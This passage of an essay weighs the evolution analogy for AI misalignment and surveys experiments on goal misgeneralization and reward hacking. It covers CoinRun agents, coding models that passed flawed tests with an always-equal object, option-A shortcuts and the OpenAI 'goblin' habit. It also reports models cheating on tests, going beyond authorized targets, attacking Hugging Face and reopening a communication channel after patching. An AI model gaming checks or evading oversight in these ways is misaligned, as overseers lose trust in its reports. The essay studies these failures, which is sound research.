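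The disagreement is partly about how much evidence human evolution provides about AI. Suppose evolution had a 1% chance of producing creatures that strive for fitness if trained minds usually adopt the training objective, and no chance if they usually don't. Observing that humans don't strive for fitness then multiplies the odds that trained minds usually don't adopt the objective by 1/0.99, an increase of about 1%. If the chance had been 50% instead of 1%, the odds would double. Pope's description of evolution is a reason to think the chance was very low. Mowshowitz is right that it wasn't quite zero, but a very small update can't support a confident prediction of disaster.

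Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection differs from AI training. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they name the amount of information each process can take in as the most important difference they know of. Selection could add only a handful of bits per generation of our ancestors, and the total had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, adjusts a network's internal numbers in whatever direction improves the score, and it can take in far more information. They also hold that any method of growing a superintelligence will probably run into complications, including methods with no parallel in biology. That may be so, but then the comparison with evolution adds little support to their argument.

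A response to the book, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, proposes that selective breeding might be a better comparison than either. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, much as developers choose which outputs to reward. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional debate between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist points to loyal dogs and meaty livestock. The pessimist replies that choosing the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbors lay less, and that selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae.

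The optimist thinks a careful breeder could have foreseen both results. She adds that AI developers can provide far closer supervision than evolution did, with billions of examples of the desired output, whereas evolution in effect selected only for genes that spread. The pessimist is unconvinced, because a system trained to seem good will seem good whether or not it is. I find the hens a more useful example than the dogs because their breeders measured the wrong thing and got exactly what they measured.

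### Whether fitness was ever the target

The analogy also assumes that evolution selected for fitness roughly as a developer trains for a score. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, denies this. He imagines breeding moths to be lighter. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for lightness, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. He lets all of the moths with two copies breed, three quarters of those with one and half of those with none, which raises the variant's share of the gene pool from 60% to 67.5%. The variant's fitness can be calculated from these figures, but he selected for lightness, and fitness only measures how strongly that selection favored the variant.

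Sotala argues that natural selection works the same way, except that the trait it favors keeps changing. Dark peppered moths did better than light ones in sooty English cities, until the air cleared and the light ones did better again. AI developers can keep their criterion fixed, so an AI should be more likely than an animal to go on doing what they selected it for.

He also thinks people have stayed fairly loyal to what evolution did select in them, which includes wanting to have sex, have children and look after them. People limited their families long before contraception, sometimes by infanticide or neglect, so contraception didn't suddenly cut a link between sex and family size. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers.

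One can accept nearly all of this and keep the warning, which doesn't require a single fixed target, only drives that once led reliably to some result and no longer do. If selection favored mounting large, shiny brown things, as Sotala's account implies, then the male on the bottle is doing exactly what selection favored, and he still leaves no offspring from it. A developer would have the same problem with an AI that faithfully pursued high ratings when the developer wanted honest work.

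Sotala's evidence weakens the more extreme version of the warning, in which new abilities make behavior depart completely from what the process favored. Human wants have stayed recognizable through enormous changes in how people live.

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, goes further and calls humans a triumph of alignment. By his estimate, humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species on a measure that roughly counts copies of their genes. He argues that if intelligence tended to turn creatures away from reproduction, we might expect to find remains of intelligent species that died out that way, but we have found none.

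A commenter called TekhneMakre objected that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not a large total. A gene might help its carriers reproduce slightly more but make every member of the species reproduce slightly less for each copy in existence. It would spread through the whole species, even if the species then died out. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, though it would have made the species more numerous. Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans would count as a success on any reasonable measure.

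The two continued their discussion in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre observed that few men are keen to donate sperm, though it would be an easy way to have many children, and that plenty of people who could raise children avoid having any. Cannell replied that many individuals fail to reproduce in most species, and that some men have committed serious crimes to father children by sperm donation. He judges success by the species as a whole. By that standard the jewel beetles have also done well, since a few males on bottles along a road don't mean the species is failing.

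TekhneMakre conceded that evolution doesn't have goals, so it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with it, but still held that a process had selected hard for one thing and produced minds that pursue another. Cannell conceded that his comparison breaks down if the first sufficiently capable AI quickly takes over the world, because there would then be no large population in which individual failures average out. He thinks such a takeover is unlikely.

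### What the sides disagree about

Some of this dispute is about which comparison to prefer, and no observation will settle that. *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the 2025 book, complains that its arguments "aren't rooted in evidence". But several of the disagreements are about facts:

- Does training on varied tasks produce systems that search for ways to reach a goal, or large collections of learned responses?
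- When several goals would earn the same score in training, which one does a system end up with, and can its developers predict that? The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks aliens watching early humans could have foreseen that we would care about sex and sugar.
- Do billions of examples pin down a system's goals, or mainly the behavior that its trainers can see?
- Do methods that keep today's systems well behaved still work on much more capable ones?
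- How closely would an AI's goals have to match ours for the result to be acceptable, and would many such systems share power or only one?

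## What experiments on AI models say about the dispute

Researchers have tested parts of this dispute by recreating the beetle's situation. They train a system in a setting where a proxy and the intended goal always coincide, then separate the two and see which one the system follows. Most of these experiments use simple games or small models, so they are better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it happens in the most capable systems.

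### Does a trained system follow the proxy?

The best-known test uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

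To find out what the agent had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so it was heading right rather than for the wall. The same training had produced a different proxy in the part of the system that predicts future reward. That part gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference.

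The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization. The failure is easy to miss from the score alone, because an agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on fixing the problem, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have scored higher only because it was better at dodging.

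A little variety in training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents went for it much more reliably, and more random placement helped further. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a wider range of percentages in three maze games. In one, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy for reaching the cheese. In two of the games, ordinary training kept producing agents that pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels separated it from the true goal. In the third, the threshold was about 1%.

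The reason resembles the arithmetic for rare bottles. Suppose each level is worth at most one point, and the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in a share α of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses points only in those levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.01 and training only gets agents to within 0.02 of the best score, training may never remove the mistake.

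Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried a method that keeps selecting levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. This worked in the cheese game even when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. But the method can't select levels that never come up unless it can also create them by editing other levels. It also needs a correct reward in the levels it selects.

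*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that nobody set up deliberately, so it avoids the objection one could raise to these games, that researchers rigged them to fail. An agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order, and it learned alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a bot that went in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had information throughout that something was wrong.

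Language models can fail in a similar way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on math problems with four answer options, where the right answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly what guessing would give. When the options were also shuffled during training, the same model got about 67% right. Some larger Qwen models kept their high accuracy even when A was always right in training, though size alone didn't determine which models failed.

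Whether developers can predict the goal in advance is a separate question. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze, some with one object and most with two in succession. They then had each agent choose between objects in hundreds of different pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, a ranking fitted to part of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would reach more often. What an agent had learned to pursue in the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

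Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history, including for kinds of training the model had not seen. This gives the optimists some support. But Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape over color, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The regularities may not carry over from one setup to another.

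So the warning is right that correct rewards can still produce the wrong goal. These experiments give much less support to the idea that this usually happens, since varying a few percent of the training examples often fixed the problem and some models never learned the wrong goal. They also don't show that the agents plan. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

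### Does knowing the difference prevent the failure?

Researchers can't ask a male beetle whether he knows that he is on a bottle, but they can ask a language model the equivalent question. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) did so throughout training in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They studied reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The reward itself was flawed in their study, unlike in CoinRun.

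One study trained coding models on programming problems and scored their programs with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. A complete set of tests, which was not used in training, showed whether a program really worked. The main model, which had 14 billion parameters, reached a pass rate of 86% on the flawed tests, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around training step 100 and then fell to 12%.

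At intervals, the researchers showed the model the same set of solutions and asked it whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether some trick could explain a difference between the two. Two other AI models graded its answers.

| What appeared | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicting what a limited test will accept | 47 |
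| Explaining how a solution exploits the gap | 103 |
| Sustained reward hacking | 164 |

These abilities also predicted later hacking. When the model hacked less than 5% of the time but often showed all three abilities, its hacking rate 20 steps later was 37%. When it already hacked 15–30% of the time but rarely showed all three, the later rate was 25%. The questions hint that a test might be limited, which could prompt the model to notice, but this can't explain why its answers changed, because the questions stayed the same throughout.

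The model's reasoning changed too. At step 40, it treated 82% of a fixed set of hacked solutions as correct. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. In one example from step 140, it wrote that its trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, then submitted the program.

The coding model could already tell a working program from a fake, and it hacked more as it got better at explaining the difference. A beetle that can't tell a bottle from a female, by contrast, would benefit from a better test, like the one the ash borer makes with his antennae. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the model's internal activity associated with the three abilities, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding without the flawed tests barely changed (61% to 59%). Ordinary failures also rose, so suppression is an imperfect fix, but the knowledge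 seems to have helped the model hack.

The models that learned to choose option A also sometimes chose a wrong option after reasoning that supported the right one. Mishra and colleagues used an AI judge to count these cases in Qwen2.5-3B, and it found them in 66% of problems, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. Under a stricter check, which looked for the right number in the reasoning, the rate was only 19%, so the true rate is quite uncertain.

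This is good evidence for the pessimists' view that understanding more won't necessarily make a system behave better. It is weaker evidence of inner misalignment, because the coding model did what its flawed tests rewarded, much like the hens that breeders selected by counting eggs. The model could also have learned a habit of producing whatever passes, without having a goal in any richer sense. The study gives the optimists some support too, because the model's answers showed warning signs about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

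### Can training create its own superstimuli?

The bottles near Dongara came from passing cars, whereas an AI model in training itself produces the outputs that a scoring system judges. The model can therefore happen to produce something the scorer overrates, and then produce more of it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case at the company.

After the launch of the model GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. To encourage this personality, OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for playful, nerdy answers. In 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers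 to the same problems without those words.

That comparison is close to the choice test that nobody ran at Dongara. On the same problem, the scorer tended to give a higher score to the answer with the creature in it. Before calling the goblin a true supernormal stimulus, one would also want evidence that people didn't find those answers nerdier, and OpenAI gives no such ratings. The 76.2% figure measures how widespread the preference was, not how strong.

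OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI thinks the habit spread through a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common, some of the model's outputs became examples for further training, and those examples made the words more common still. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The beetle case has no such loop, because a male beetle on a bottle doesn't cause anyone to make more bottles.

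This case makes Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that training gives AIs strange impulses more plausible, since hardly anyone would have predicted that a reward for nerdiness would lead a model to mention goblins so often. But using a word too often isn't the same as planning to achieve a goal. The habit was also easy to spot, and one that users couldn't see might have lasted much longer.

### Can developers correct proxies faster than selection does?

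Cockroaches took several years and many deaths to stop eating glucose bait. OpenAI noticed the goblins in November and retired the Nerdy personality in March, then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and goblins became more common again in that model even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI gave its coding tool an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The instruction suppresses mentions of goblins without removing the learned habit.

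Researchers have measured rates of reward hacking in successive models. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of results published by the AI company Anthropic, compares its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview on tasks that can't be done honestly. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, would go beyond their authorized target on difficult or impossible tasks.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
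|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| Same, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| Same, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
| Going beyond the authorized target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

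The later model did better in every row, but newer models don't always do better. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The cheating made it hard to measure the model's ability. When cheating counted as failure, Sol could complete tasks that would take a person 11.3 hours about half the time, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. When cheating counted as success, that task length rose to more than 270 hours.

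*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports mixed results on whether more capable models hack more. Two of the comparisons it cites found that they generally do, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third found the opposite. But the survey does find that the hacking has become more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Earlier that month, OpenAI had discovered that its models were exploiting an internal system and had patched the flaws. Within days, the models found another way to use the same system to communicate.

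GPT-6 Astra's 0% comes from a test that OpenAI designed with the Hugging Face attack in mind. The improvement was smaller on a broader set of tasks, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI adds that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show.

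Smaller experiments show that a fix can work in one setting and fail in another. Beigi and colleagues began rewarding a model that hacked about 40% of the time for passing the complete tests. Hacking fell to 3%, but the model's ability to recognize and explain hacks hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 the first time. Mishra and colleagues retrained their option-A models on shuffled options, and some recovered well on math. But on 50 questions from other subjects, two of the three retrained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time.

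Developers can correct faults faster than natural selection can. OpenAI released Astra only about ten weeks after METR's evaluation of Sol, without having to wait for a chance mutation. This supports the optimists' view that close supervision gives developers an advantage that evolution lacked. It is much less certain that their corrections last, because developers can only correct what they measure. Selection by poisoned bait produced cockroaches that avoid glucose rather than the poison, and training could likewise produce a model that behaves well only in situations that look like tests.
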